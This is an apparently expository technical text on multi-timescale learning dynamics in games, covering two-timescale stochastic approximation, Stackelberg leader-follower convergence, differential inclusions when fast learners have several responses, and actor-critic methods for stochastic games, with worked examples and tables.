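Here β(Q) is a smoothed best response. With entropy smoothing, it gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/τ). The strategy steps ηᵢ shrink faster than the value steps μₙ, so the value estimates keep up with the opponents' changing strategies. A player needs to see only its own actions and rewards.

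If all players use the same ηᵢ, their strategies follow the flow that moves each πᵢ towards its smoothed best response. Leslie and Collins prove that this equal-rate version converges in two-player zero-sum games and in partnership games, where everyone receives the same payoff. The limit is the quantal response equilibrium of the earlier sections, which they call a Nash distribution. For small τ, the equal-rate version fails to converge in Jordan's and Shapley's games, where a limit cycle is an attractor.

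Their remedy is to give every player a different clock. Number the players from slowest to fastest, with ηᵢ/ηⱼ tending to zero whenever i is less than j. Then hold everyone still except player N, the fastest, whose strategy moves straight to its smoothed response to the others. Now let player N−1 move as well, with player N always at that response. If player N−1 also has a single stable strategy for each choice by players 1 to N−2, substitute it too. Repeating this leaves one equation, for player 1:

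dπ₁/dt = β₁( all the other players' responses to π₁ ) − π₁.

Leslie and Collins have to assume that each substitution is possible, meaning that every player between the slowest and the fastest has a single, globally stable strategy at its stage. They call this assumption fairly restrictive. It fails in partnership games with three or more players, because two fast players who have to coordinate may have several stable ways of doing so. In a two-player game no player is in between, so the assumption holds automatically, but they still have no general convergence theorem for such games. *Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2021) uses the same recursion to find the limits of N coupled updates in general.

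### Matching pennies with N players

In the N-player version of Jordan's game, each player wins by matching the next player, except the last, who wins by differing from the first. Suppose player 1 plays heads with probability above ½. Player N's smoothed response is then to play heads with probability below ½, so player N−1's is too, and so on down to player 2. Player 1 wants to match player 2, so its probability of heads falls. If player 1's probability is below ½, it rises by the same reasoning, so play converges to the even mix from every starting point.

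With three players, τ = 0.2 and player 1's probability at 0.6, player 3 responds with 0.27 and player 2 with 0.09. Player 1's smoothed response is then 0.016, so its probability falls quickly. When all three players learn at the same speed with the same τ, the equilibrium has eigenvalues 0.25 ± 2.17i and is unstable. The result does not depend on the order of the players' speeds.

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not rule out this convergence, even though every player's rule is uncoupled. Its proof requires a rule that rests exactly at the Nash equilibrium of every game close to Jordan's. Smoothed responses rest slightly off the equilibrium in most of those games, but smoothing also adds a term −πᵢ to each player's motion that pulls the player back. Without such a term, different speeds do not help in Jordan's game. If the three players move at speeds 1, κ and κ², the three eigenvalues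 are only multiplied by κ, so the equilibrium still repels.

### Shapley's game

Shapley's game has only two players, so convergence depends on the slow player's equation. That player's strategy has three probabilities that sum to 1, which makes the flow two-dimensional. Leslie and Collins compute the flow's divergence, the rate at which it expands or shrinks small areas. The term −π₁ contributes −2, and they show that the double response β₁(β₂(π₁)) contributes at most 0. The divergence is therefore at most −2 everywhere, and by the planar result of Benaïm and Hirsch the flow has no cycles. The game has only one Nash distribution, the even mix, so the strategies converge to it with probability 1.

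At τ = 0.1 the slow player's eigenvalues at the even mix are −6.6 ± 9.6i, whereas at equal speeds the unstable pair is 0.67 ± 2.89i. Convergence to the even mix is not necessarily better for the players, because it gives them a lower payoff than the six-cell cycle.

### What carries over to policy gradient

Leslie and Collins's rule moves a strategy part of the way towards a softmax of learned action values, whereas REINFORCE follows an estimate of the payoff's slope. Because their rule is not a policy gradient, their theorems about particular games do not directly apply to policy-gradient learners. Borkar's theorem and the recursion still apply, because they hold for any updates of this form with single responses.

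Natural policy gradient with an entropy bonus of strength τ gives much the same results in the games above. With the slow player fixed, the fast player's softmax parameters settle at its payoffs divided by τ, which is exactly the smoothed best response. The slow player therefore faces the same opponent as before, and its flow has the same rest points. In N-player matching pennies, the argument about signs still holds without changes. In Shapley's game, the slow player's flow, written in its softmax parameters, has a divergence below −2τ everywhere, so cycles are again impossible. These learners do not need separate action values, because the policy-gradient estimate is already unbiased for the opponents' current policies.

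In individual Q-learning, a related rule, the strategy is a smoothed response to the current value estimates. *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, by Leslie and Collins, reports that giving players different learning rates also makes this rule converge in some games where the basic version does not.

### A fixed speed ratio

If the ratio of the slow learner's step size to the fast learner's tends to zero, the slow learner's steps must shrink so fast that it makes little progress. In the example above, it covered 20 units of flow time in a million steps. It would have covered 63 if its steps had always been a tenth the size of the fast learner's.

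Borkar's theorem does not apply at a fixed ratio κ, which leaves only the limit-set theorem for the full flow. The fast learner never fully catches up with the slow one, so we need to know how large κ must be for the learners to converge.

A zero-sum game with two numbers has an exact answer. Let

f(x, y) = x²/2 + xy + y²/4,

where x is chosen to raise f and y to lower it, and y learns κ times as fast. The flow is

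dx/dt = x + y, dy/dt = −κ(x + y/2).

The origin is the only rest point. The eigenvalues there have sum 1 − κ/2 and product κ/2, which is positive, so the origin attracts the flow exactly when κ is greater than 2.

| κ | Eigenvalues | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 ± 0.66i | spirals outwards |
| 2 | ±i | closed orbits |
| 4 | −0.5 ± 1.32i | spirals inwards |
| 20 | −1.3 and −7.7 | approaches without spiralling |

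The origin is not a Nash equilibrium. If y stays at 0, the payoff of x is x²/2, which is lowest at the origin, and moving to x = 1 would gain ½. But y's best reply to x is −2x, which turns the payoff into x²/2 − 2x² + x² = −x²/2. If x must commit first, the origin is therefore its best choice. This makes the origin the Stackelberg equilibrium with x as leader and y as follower.

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, extend this to smooth zero-sum games in any number of dimensions. The game above is their first example, halved and with its sign reversed. They show that a rest point where the relevant curvatures are not zero attracts the flow for every κ above some finite κ* if and only if it is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium with the slow player as leader. They construct κ* as an eigenvalue of a matrix of second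 derivatives. When each player chooses a single number, κ* is the upward curvature of f in x divided by its upward curvature in y, which here is 1 divided by ½, or 2. A strict local Nash equilibrium attracts the flow at every κ.

Conversely, they prove that a rest point which attracts at equal speeds but is not a local Stackelberg equilibrium loses its stability once κ is large enough. In the game x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂²/2 from the previous section, for example, the origin attracts every trajectory at equal speeds but repels them if player 2 learns more than twice as fast as player 1. If player 1 learns faster, the origin still attracts, and it is then player 2's best commitment.

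Finite ratios of learning speeds also restore convergence for Leslie and Collins's smoothed responses, at least near the equilibrium. The table assumes exact action values. In the three-player game, κ is the ratio of each player's learning speed to that of the next slower player.

| Game | τ | κ needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three-player matching pennies | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Three-player matching pennies | 0.1 | 10.1 |
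| Shapley's game | 0.15 | 2.9 |
| Shapley's game | 0.1 | 12.0 |

The less the players smooth their responses, the larger the difference in speed has to be.

More separation is not always better. In the game with threshold 2, convergence is fastest at a κ of about 12, and beyond that the slower eigenvalue moves back towards −1. *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics* (2025) derives convergence rates for quadratic games in general. A large ratio does more harm when gradients are noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) studies zero-sum problems that are well behaved for the fast player but arbitrary for the slow one. In these problems, the ratio has to be of order c², where c is a condition number that measures how unevenly the objective curves. A ratio of smaller order gives no uniform guarantee of convergence.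 Above c², increasing the ratio only raises the lower bound on the error, because the slow player either learns very slowly or picks up more of the fast player's noise.

Fiez and Ratliff's result is local. The neighbourhood from which a run converges may be very small, and they point out that a large κ does not rule out limit cycles elsewhere. In the almost bilinear game of Hsieh and colleagues, no value of κ removes the cycle. With y learning κ times as fast as x, the flow is dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = κ(x + ε(y − y³)). The eigenvalues at the origin add up to κε, which is positive, so the origin repels. Eliminating y gives Rayleigh's equation for sustained vibrations, which has an attracting cycle for every κ.

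### Speed multiplies damping but does not create it

Matching pennies has no curvature for a speed ratio to work on. If player 2 learns κ times as fast, the natural-gradient flow is

dp/dt = p(1−p)(4q−2), dq/dt = −κ·q(1−q)(4p−2).

The quantity κ·ln(p(1−p)) + ln(q(1−q)) stays constant along each orbit, by the same cancellation as at equal speeds, so the orbits stay closed for every κ. The orbits that start from p = 0.6 and q = 0.75 cover the following ranges.

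| κ | Slow player's p | Fast player's q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.003 to 0.997 |

A larger κ keeps the slow player closer to the even mix, but never lets it settle there, and drives the fast player to nearly pure play. Borkar's theorem does not apply even when the ratio grows without limit, because the fast player still has no single response at p = ½. The next section covers that case.

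If player 2 has an entropy bonus of strength τ and player 1 has none, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium add up to −κτ, so the flow spirals inwards. At τ = 0.1, each lap shortens the distance to the equilibrium by 27% if κ = 1 and by 80% if κ = 25. If only the slow player has the bonus, the eigenvalues add up to −τ whatever κ is, so the extra speed adds no damping. The speed ratio multiplies the fast player's own curvature, which is zero in matching pennies without a bonus. *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics* also relies on strong smoothing. It proves convergence for players who choose whole probability distributions, even on objectives with the wrong local curvature, if the temperature is high.

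### Who leads

In a zero-sum game, the slow gradient learner ends up where a leader would, but in a general-sum game it may not.

Suppose two firms choose quantities x and y and sell at the price 1 − x − y, with no costs. At the Nash equilibrium, both produce 1/3 and earn 1/9. If firm 1 commits to x first, firm 2 replies with y = (1 − x)/2, so firm 1 does best at x = 1/2 and earns 1/8, while firm 2 earns 1/16. If firm 1 is instead a very slow gradient learner, substituting firm 2's reply into firm 1's gradient, 1 − 2x − y, gives 1/2 − 3x/2. Firm 1 therefore settles at the Nash quantity, x = 1/3, and earns only the Nash profit of 1/9.

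The gradient leaves out how y will react. To lead, a learner has to follow the total derivative, which also includes the effect of the follower's response on the leader's payoff. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) analyses this rule for a slow leader and a fast gradient-following opponent. In the example above, the total derivative is ½ − x, and firm 1 reaches ½. The rule needs information about the follower's payoff, so the leader is not an independent learner. In zero-sum games the extra term vanishes at the follower's optimum, so plain gradient steps are enough there.

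A slow player can get the same effect without knowing the opponent's payoff, if it judges each choice only after the opponent has adapted. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) studies a decision-maker facing people who adapt to its model, such as a spam filter and spammers. If the filter stays fixed for months, spammers write whatever gets past it, so the filter leads. If spammers adapt weekly and the filter retrains every few hours, they learn which messages still do well after retraining, and in effect they lead. The paper shows that the decision-maker can reach either Stackelberg equilibrium by choosing how often it updates. In a logistic regression example, both sides prefer the equilibrium where the strategic agents lead.

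In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) observed this with 20 people. Each person moved a mouse or a finger to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible, while a machine adjusted its own action by gradient descent on a different cost. With the slowest machine, the pair ended near the Nash equilibrium. With the fastest, they ended near the Stackelberg equilibrium led by the human, where the human's cost was lower. The researchers stress that two gradient learners would not have shown this shift, since changing the speeds in simultaneous gradient play does not move its rest points.

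When a game has several equilibria, learning speed can still decide which one the players reach, and either the faster or the slower learner can benefit. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (Xu, Yachbes and Zhang, 2026) uses a battle of the sexes game in which the players get 1 and 0.1 if both choose A, 0.1 and 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. It pairs multiplicative weights with a learner that splits each loss among several copies of the same algorithm, and so learns about half as fast here. Over 100 runs of 1,000 rounds, the faster learner averaged 0.70 and the slower one 0.36. Raising the slower learner's rate to compensate changed the averages to 0.53 and 0.55.

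The replicator flow has the same bias. Suppose both players start at an even mix and player 2 learns twice as fast. Player 1's probability of A starts to fall once player 2's drops below 1/11. By then player 1's has reached only 0.64, so both end at B, the equilibrium that the fast player prefers. If both instead start at their favourite action with probability 0.99, the fast player switches first and they end at A. Xu and colleagues also point out that the outcome depends on the starting positions. In biology, *The Red King Effect* describes how, when two species evolve a mutually beneficial relationship, the slower-evolving one is likely to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits.

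Learning speed can also matter before learners reach equilibrium. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) simulates two groups of commuters on the Amsterdam metro whose learning rates differ by up to a factor of five. In some network configurations, the groups still reach the Nash equilibrium, but only after thousands of inefficient steps during which the faster learners have shorter journeys. In one case, the slower learners have longer journeys than they would at equilibrium.

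### Agreeing on the roles

When one designer trains all the learners, choosing which one learns slowly only requires setting two learning rates. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a perception network as the fast follower and a control network as the slow leader, with a ratio of learning rates that shrinks over time. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a policy the leader and its learned model of the environment the follower. On a simulated hopping robot, the score collapsed to about 3.3 when the policy's rate was at least as large as the model's, and stayed high when the model learned much faster, for example at 0.01 against the policy's 0.0001. The learners in both papers are components of a single system, and the collapse could have causes other than a lost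 equilibrium.

Making the follower learn faster may only reduce the error in the values that the leader learns from. This is true in the tabular case of *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), which treats the alignment of language models as a leader–follower game, because the follower's objective there does not depend on the leader's policy.

Separate agents have no designer to assign their learning speeds, and strongly independent ones cannot agree on them either. Leslie and Collins suggest that each player draw its own decay rate at random. If player i uses steps of size n^(−ρᵢ), with ρᵢ drawn from a continuous distribution between ½ and 1, then with probability 1 no two players have the same exponent, so for any two players the ratio of the smaller step to the larger tends to zero. Each player must still learn its action values faster than it changes its strategy, but the players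 don't need to communicate.

The ratio of the players' learning speeds can take very long to become large enough to be useful. With exponents of 0.60 and 0.65, one player is only twice as fast as the other after a million steps, and ten times as fast after 10²⁰ steps. If the players draw their exponents uniformly, they reach the ratio of 12 that stabilises Shapley's game at τ = 0.1 within a thousand steps in about 8% of cases, and within a million in about 41%.

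## When the faster learner has no single response

The two-timescale theorem of 1997 assumes that, for every policy of the slow learner, the fast learner has one response to which it converges from any starting policy. The assumption fails if the fast learner has several stable responses, or if there are several fast learners and they keep cycling. The slow learner's policy alone then no longer determines how it moves. A weaker theorem still holds, in which a set of possible directions replaces the single direction of the smaller flow.

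### Two stable responses

The almost bilinear game of Hsieh and colleagues, which has an attracting cycle at equal speeds, shows what happens with two responses. One player changes x to lower

Φ(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

and the other changes y to raise it. If y learns κ times as fast, the flow is

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = κ(x + ε(y − y³)).

With x fixed, y is at rest wherever x = ε(y³ − y). Only one value of y satisfies this equation if |x| is greater than 0.385ε, but three do if |x| is smaller. Of the three, the outer two are stable because they are peaks of the fast player's payoff, and the middle one is an unstable valley. At x = 0, the peaks are at y = 1 and y = −1, and the valley is at y = 0.

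Suppose y is at the positive peak. Since y is positive, x falls and the peak moves towards smaller y. At x = −0.385ε the peak has reached y = 0.577, where it merges with the valley and disappears. The only response left is y = −1.155, and y moves there almost at once, raising the faster learner's payoff from −0.083ε to 0.667ε. Now y is negative, so x rises to 0.385ε, where the negative peak disappears in the same way and y jumps from −0.577 to 1.155. Then the cycle repeats. Engineers call this pattern of slow drift interrupted by jumps a relaxation oscillation.

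The duration of a lap follows from the curve x = ε(y³ − y) that y moves along. A small change dy changes x by ε(3y² − 1)dy, and x moves at velocity −y, so the change takes time ε(1/y − 3y)dy. Integrating from y = 1.155 down to y = 0.577 gives ε(3/2 − ln 2), or 0.807ε. The other half of the lap takes equally long, so a full lap takes 1.61ε. Time here is x's flow time, the running sum of x's step sizes.

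This calculation ignores the time the jumps take, which is reasonable if κε² is large. For ε = 0.1, the flow has these periods.

| κ | κε² | One lap, in x's flow time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 6.29 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.191 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.163 |

As κ grows, the swing in x shrinks from about ±1.155 and levels off at ±0.0385, which is 0.385ε. The swing in y stays near ±1.155. The theorem of Fiez and Ratliff does not apply here because the game's only rest point, the origin, is not a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium.

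### A set of possible directions

A differential inclusion is a differential equation whose right-hand side is a set of directions, any of which a trajectory may take at each moment. For a slow learner, each direction comes from one way the fast learner could divide its time.

Write G(x, y) for the slow learner's drift and H(x, y) for the fast learner's, as before. Freeze x and let the fast learner follow dy/dt = H(x, y) for a long time. The shares of time that it spends in different regions approach an invariant measure, a probability distribution that the fast flow leaves unchanged. If there are several invariant measures, each gives its own average of G. The slow learner's inclusion is

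dx/dt ∈ A(x), where A(x) = { average of G(x, y) under η : η is an invariant measure of the fast flow at x }.

With a single response y*(x), the only invariant measure puts all its weight on y*(x), so A(x) contains just G(x, y*(x)), as in the 1997 theorem. In the game above, the invariant measures are the point masses at the three rest points and their mixtures. At x = 0, the possible averages of −y fill the interval from −1 to 1. At x = 0.2ε, the rest points are −0.879, −0.209 and 1.088, so A(x) runs from −1.088 to 0.879. Beyond ±0.385ε, A(x) contains only one direction, which points back towards zero.

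Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, proves that this inclusion governs the slow learner even when the fast learner has no single response. He keeps the other assumptions of the 1997 theorem, including a ratio of step sizes bₙ/aₙ that tends to zero. The main step takes any smooth function f of the fast policy. Over a fixed stretch of slow time, f can change only by a bounded amount, because the run is bounded, while the amount of fast time that passes grows without limit. The average rate at which the fast drift changes f must therefore tend to zero. A measure is invariant when this average rate is zero for every f, so the fast learner's time shares approach an invariant measure.

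Borkar also shows that the set of invariant measures at each x is non-empty and convex, and that a limit of invariant measures at nearby policies is itself invariant at x. These properties make the inclusion regular enough for the 2005 extension of the limit-set theorem by Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Sylvain Sorin. With probability 1, the slow learner's path ends up following trajectories inside an internally chain-transitive set of the inclusion. The definition of such a set changes slightly because several trajectories can now start at one point. A set is invariant if each of its points has a trajectory through it that stays in the set forever, and each piece of a chain may be any trajectory that stays in the set.

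The extra freedom can weaken the conclusion. In the game above, A(x) contains zero and values of both signs for every x between −0.385ε and 0.385ε. Every point of this interval is therefore a rest point of the inclusion, and every closed subinterval is chain transitive. For example, x could rest at 0.2ε if y spent 45% of its time at 1.088 and 55% at −0.879. The theorem confines x to the interval but does not determine whether x stops or keeps sweeping from end to end, as it does in the relaxation cycle.

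Several earlier theorems led up to this one. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Differential Inclusions* (2011) allowed set-valued drifts on both timescales. *Stochastic recursive inclusion in two timescales* (2015) extended that framework to problems where the fast learner has more than one minimum, and applied it to constrained optimisation. Yaji and Bhatnagar (2016), in *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions in two timescales with non-additive iterate dependent Markov noise*, added noise that is correlated over time and depends on the learners' current parameters. They assume that the fast motion has one globally attracting set for each slow parameter, and that this set does not suddenly expand when the slow parameter changes a little. In the example, this set is the single response when x is far from zero, and otherwise the interval between the two peaks.

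### The balanced mixture

At x = 0 the two peaks, y = 1 and y = −1, both earn the fast player ε/4. Suppose it chooses between them with equal probability. It cannot do better against x = 0, and the slow player cannot do better either, because the term xy averages to zero for every x. These strategies form a mixed equilibrium, although the game has no equilibrium in which each player picks one number. The mixed equilibrium is also a rest point of the inclusion, with half the weight on each peak.

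A fast learner that follows its gradient without noise does not produce this mixture. At x = 0 it sits on one peak, so x moves away at speed 1. Once x passes zero, the other peak is higher, but the gradient gives only the local slope, so the learner stays on its peak until that peak disappears. It spends 56% of each lap on the lower peak and earns an average of 0.232ε over the lap, slightly less than the equilibrium payoff of 0.25ε.

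If the fast learner instead compared the two peaks and always jumped to the higher one, y would be positive whenever x is positive, so x would fall, and negative whenever x is negative, so x would rise. The set of directions would contain more than one element only at x = 0, and that point would be the only chain-transitive set. The slow learner would settle there while y kept switching between the peaks.

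Noise can have the same effect if the fast learner's steps do not shrink and the slow learner is slow enough. Take ε = 0.1, gradient noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a fast step size of 0.01. At x = 0, the standard formula for escape over a barrier gives about 660,000 steps for y to cross from one peak to the other. If x barely moves during many crossings, y has a single long-run distribution, with density proportional to e^(2Φ(x,y)/a), where a is the fast step size. The average of y then has the same sign as x, so x drifts to zero and stays nearby. The slow step size must be well below 2·10⁻⁷ for this to happen, because otherwise x completes a lap before y crosses.

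At a fast step size of aₙ = 0.001, the formula gives about 10²⁶ steps per crossing. If aₙ = n^−0.6, the fast learner reaches that step size after 100,000 steps. The crossing time grows exponentially in 1/aₙ, while the ratio between the two learners' speeds grows only as a power of n. Jumps caused by noise therefore stop mattering, except just before a peak disappears, and the run follows the relaxation cycle.

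Borkar discusses whether noise could pick out one invariant measure in general. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell's theory of small random perturbations suggests that noise should favour particular stable attractors of the fast flow. But the theory requires noise that fades much more slowly than it does under the usual step sizes, and Borkar leaves the question open.

### Several fast learners

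Two fast learners can keep cycling even when neither has several stable responses. This matters for a slow learner only if the fast learners' invariant measures give different averages.

In two-action zero-sum games they do, as long as the pair stays away from pure strategies. Suppose two players play matching pennies, and a slow third player sets the prize z that player 1 wins from player 2 when both coins show heads. The other payoffs stay at 1 and −1, so at equilibrium each player shows heads with probability 2/(3+z). Let the third player earn 0.84z when both coins show heads and lose 0.16z otherwise. The slope of its expected payoff in z is then pq − 0.16, where p and q are the two players' current probabilities of heads.

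If the pair learns by natural policy gradient, p and q average to their equilibrium values p* and q* over a lap, as in ordinary matching pennies. Player 1's log-odds ℓ₁ change at the rate (3+z)(q − q*). Since p − p* depends only on ℓ₁, its product with this rate integrates to zero over a lap, so the average of (p − p*)(q − q*) is zero. The average of pq is therefore p*q* on orbits of every size, and the third player's average slope is 4/(3+z)² − 0.16, which is 0.09 at z = 1 and zero at z = 2. The prize converges to 2 while the pair keeps cycling.

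The condition about pure strategies is needed because the four corners of the square are also rest points of the natural-gradient flow. At the corner where both players always show heads, the slope would be 0.84. With more than two actions, each player's average policy still matches an equilibrium, but the average of a product such as pq may not equal the product of the averages.

When fast learners cycle in a general-sum game, a slow learner can move in the opposite direction from the one their equilibrium predicts. Suppose two fast learners play Shapley's game, and a slow third player, who controls z, earns 0.8z when neither of them wins and loses 0.2z otherwise, without affecting their payoffs. At the pair's equilibrium, a third of plays have no winner, so the third player would raise z. On the six-cell cycle, one of the pair wins almost all the time, so the slope of the third player's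 payoff in z is close to −0.2 and the third player lowers z.

If the third player instead earned z in some of the six cells and lost z in the others, its average slope would not settle, because visits to each cell keep getting longer. With step sizes n^−0.6 for the pair and n^−0.95 for the third player, a visit that begins after a million steps lasts another 1.6 million. In that time the third player covers about two units of its own flow time, a tenth of what it had covered before. It therefore responds to the cells one after another, and the inclusion has to allow for each cell's direction separately.

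### Three meanings of a mixture

Writers often describe the outcome of learning as a mixture of several limit points, and the phrase has at least three meanings.

In a game where two players each earn 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, learners that start from an even mix end at either of the two matching outcomes, each in half the runs. Benaïm's result about reachable attractors, which Leslie and Collins quote, explains why both outcomes occur. *Stochastic approximations of set-valued dynamical systems* (2009) extends that result to differential inclusions, under assumptions on the step sizes and the noise. Averaging the final policies over runs gives two players who both mix evenly and earn an expected payoff of ½, although every run ends with both players choosing the same action and earning 1.

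It can also refer to the time that one run spends in different parts of its limit set. On the relaxation cycle, y is positive half the time and negative half the time, so y averages 0, as does x. If the fast player used the average y = 0 as its policy, it would be in the valley and earn nothing. If it instead drew y at random from the values y held during a lap, it would earn 0.232ε whatever x was, because those values average 0. The fast player can earn at most 0.25ε when x = 0, so x = 0 and the random y together are within 0.018ε of an equilibrium. Hsieh and colleagues also plot time-averaged runs and find that the averages can settle at points that are not rest points of the flow.

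Finally, it can refer to the averaged push on a slow learner, which is an element of A(x). This average describes the slow learner's motion only if the fast learner visits every part of the mixture before x moves much.

An even mixture of y = 1 and y = −1 could therefore describe a hundred runs frozen at x = 0 with fifty on each peak, approximately describe a single run on the relaxation cycle, or describe a fast learner that keeps crossing between the peaks while x hardly moves. The mixture keeps x at zero only in the last case.

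### Best responses that jump

In matching pennies with a slow player 1 and a fast player 2, player 2's best response jumps at p = ½. If player 2 takes gradient steps on its probability of heads, q, then q goes to 0 whenever p is above ½ and to 1 whenever p is below. Player 1 then follows a differential inclusion in which dp/dt is −2 for p above ½, 2 for p below ½, and anything from −2 to 2 at ½. The only chain-transitive set is p = ½, so p converges to ½ as the speed ratio κ grows without limit. At a fixed κ, p keeps oscillating by at most ½/√κ around ½, which is 0.05 at κ = 100, while q may oscillate over its whole range.

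With natural policy gradient, q = 0 and q = 1 are rest points for every p, although one of them is unstable. Both belong to the set of possible responses, so the inclusion allows p to rest anywhere. This matters in practice because q falls exponentially while p is above ½ and takes just as long to recover once p is below ½, and p keeps falling during the recovery. This is why the slow player's range in the previous section's table never becomes narrower than 0.40 to 0.60, however large κ is. If κ instead grows slowly during the run and there is no noise, the swing shrinks roughly like κ^(−1/3).

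*Multi-type random game dynamics* (Vyas, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies a population whose choices jump in this way. The model has one timescale, and no player improves with practice. Players of several types arrive one at a time and act once, each picking the action that is best for its type given the shares of earlier players who chose each action. These shares follow a recursion with step size 1/t, whose drift is discontinuous wherever some type is indifferent between two actions. On such a border, the inclusion allows every weighted average of the drifts on either side.

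They prove that the shares end up in a chain-transitive set of this inclusion. The proof assumes that

- payoff differences vary continuously with the shares,
- each border splits the set of possible shares in two, with finitely many regions overall,
- the point that the shares head for in any region does not lie on a border,
- borders meet at only finitely many points.

With two actions and finitely many points of indifference, the shares converge with probability 1 to a single point. With three or more actions, a cycle through several regions can be a chain-transitive set. This second result also requires linear payoffs, and the drifts on the two sides of every border must cross it in the same direction, so that no trajectory slides along it. The existence of a closed trajectory is a further assumption, which one can check case by case.

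Their main example is a queue with a free standard line, a moderate line with a fee and less crowding, and an expensive premium line with no crowding. Some customers minimise their total cost. Others compare themselves with people in the other lines and have cyclic preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors. They prefer moderate to standard, premium to moderate, and standard to premium. Suppose the moderate line costs 0.6 plus 0.4 times its share of customers, and the premium line costs 1.

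If fewer than 28.6% of customers are of the comparing type, the inclusion has a rest point with 71.4% in the standard line and 28.6% in the moderate one. There the cost-minded customers are indifferent, since the standard line costs them 0.714 in crowding and the moderate line costs 0.6 + 0.4·0.286 = 0.714. Between 28.6% and two thirds, the cost-minded customers stay in the standard line and the comparing type stays in the moderate one. Above two thirds a cycle becomes possible, and Vyas and colleagues show a simulated queue that keeps cycling. The laps in their simulations get longer with time, as expected with steps of 1/t, because a lap of constant flow time multiplies the number of arrivals so far by a constant factor.

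All the rest points they identify, including those on borders, are equilibria of the population game. They warn that such a point can attract, repel, or attract in some directions and repel in others. For some settings above two thirds, the inclusion has both a cycle and a rest point with a third of the customers in each line, so play need not settle at the rest point even though it is an equilibrium.

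### Fast beliefs and a slow shared model

Set-valued averages also appear when the fast quantities are beliefs. *Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who meet in pairs and try to predict one another. All agents share a small set of prototypes, each a probability distribution over actions. Each agent holds a belief about which prototype each opponent resembles, and plays a softmax response to the resulting prediction. Beliefs change after every observed action, while the prototypes change only after a batch of observations, by a gradient step that makes the observed actions more likely. This slow update improves predictive fit, so it is not a policy gradient, and the agents' own choices determine which data it uses.

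With the prototypes frozen, the beliefs may have several long-run distributions. Shukla and colleagues prove that the prototypes' limit set is chain transitive for the differential inclusion that averages over all these distributions. If each set of prototypes has only one such distribution, and the resulting flow has a globally stable rest point, the prototypes converge to that point. It need not be a Nash equilibrium, because agents respond to learned predictions that can be wrong.

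The theorem requires the usual two conditions on the prototypes' step sizes, smooth and bounded gradients, and a penalty that keeps the prototypes bounded. It also requires the beliefs to follow a fixed random process while the prototypes are frozen, which can fail if opponents change on a schedule. The most demanding assumption is that the total effect of the difference between batch averages and true long-run averages vanishes.

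Shukla and colleagues show that this last assumption holds if the beliefs approach their long-run behaviour exponentially fast and the batches grow. For example, suppose the m-th update has step size m^−0.6 and uses m^0.5 observations. The 10,000th update then uses 100 observations, and its error is at most of order 1/100. The sum of step size times error over all updates is finite. Shukla and colleagues do not prove that beliefs mix this fast in their full model.

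Their main experiments do not satisfy these conditions. They use batches of two observations and no penalty, and they keep step sizes constant so that the prototypes could continue to adapt when opponents changed. The opponents switch behaviour on a schedule instead of learning. On twelve games with three actions each, the method had an average regret of 163 after switches, compared with 187 to 208 for three alternatives, but the theorem does not explain this advantage. They also ran a pilot with shrinking steps, growing batches and a penalty, but it lasted only 80 prototype updates on three two-action games, and they do not treat it as a check of the assumptions.

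## Games with changing states: actors, critics and several timescales

When actions also change the state, a learner has to judge each action by its immediate reward and by the value of the state it leads to. That value depends on how all the players will act later, which changes as they learn. Policies and value estimates therefore depend on each other. Most convergence proofs for games with states handle this by having the learners update the two at different speeds.

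### A second loop

A small game with two states and a discount factor γ of 0.9 shows the loop. In state A the players play matching pennies. If both show heads, play moves to state B, and otherwise it stays in A. In B neither player has a choice. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2, and play returns to A.

Let V(A) and V(B) be player 1's values of the two states, and let d = 0.9·(V(B) − V(A)) be the extra future payoff from reaching B. In state A, two heads are worth 1 + d to player 1, and the other three cells are worth 1 or −1 as usual. In the equilibrium of this stage game, both players show heads with probability 2/(4 + d). Players who believe the two states are equally valuable should show heads half the time, and players who believe B is worth 1 more than A should show heads with probability 0.41. The true equilibrium values are V(A) = 1.59 and V(B) = 2.43, which give a probability of 0.42.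 The value estimates determine the prize for two heads in this game, as the slow third player did in the previous section.

Shapley's 1953 paper also gives a method for computing the values of a zero-sum game. It starts from any guess, solves the stage game in every state, takes the results as the new values, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 the error falls at least tenfold in 22 passes. Independent learners do not know the stage game's payoffs, so they cannot solve it directly and have to learn its equilibrium by playing. Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that the stage game changes while the players are learning.

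In an actor-critic algorithm, each learner has a critic that estimates payoffs and an actor that adjusts the policy. The critic's estimate of each action's current payoff must change faster than the actor's policy to keep up with the other players' policies. Some algorithms add an estimate of each state's long-run value that changes more slowly still, so that the stage games stay nearly constant while the actors learn to play them. By the reasoning behind Borkar's theorem, each part then moves as if the faster parts had already settled and the slower ones were fixed.

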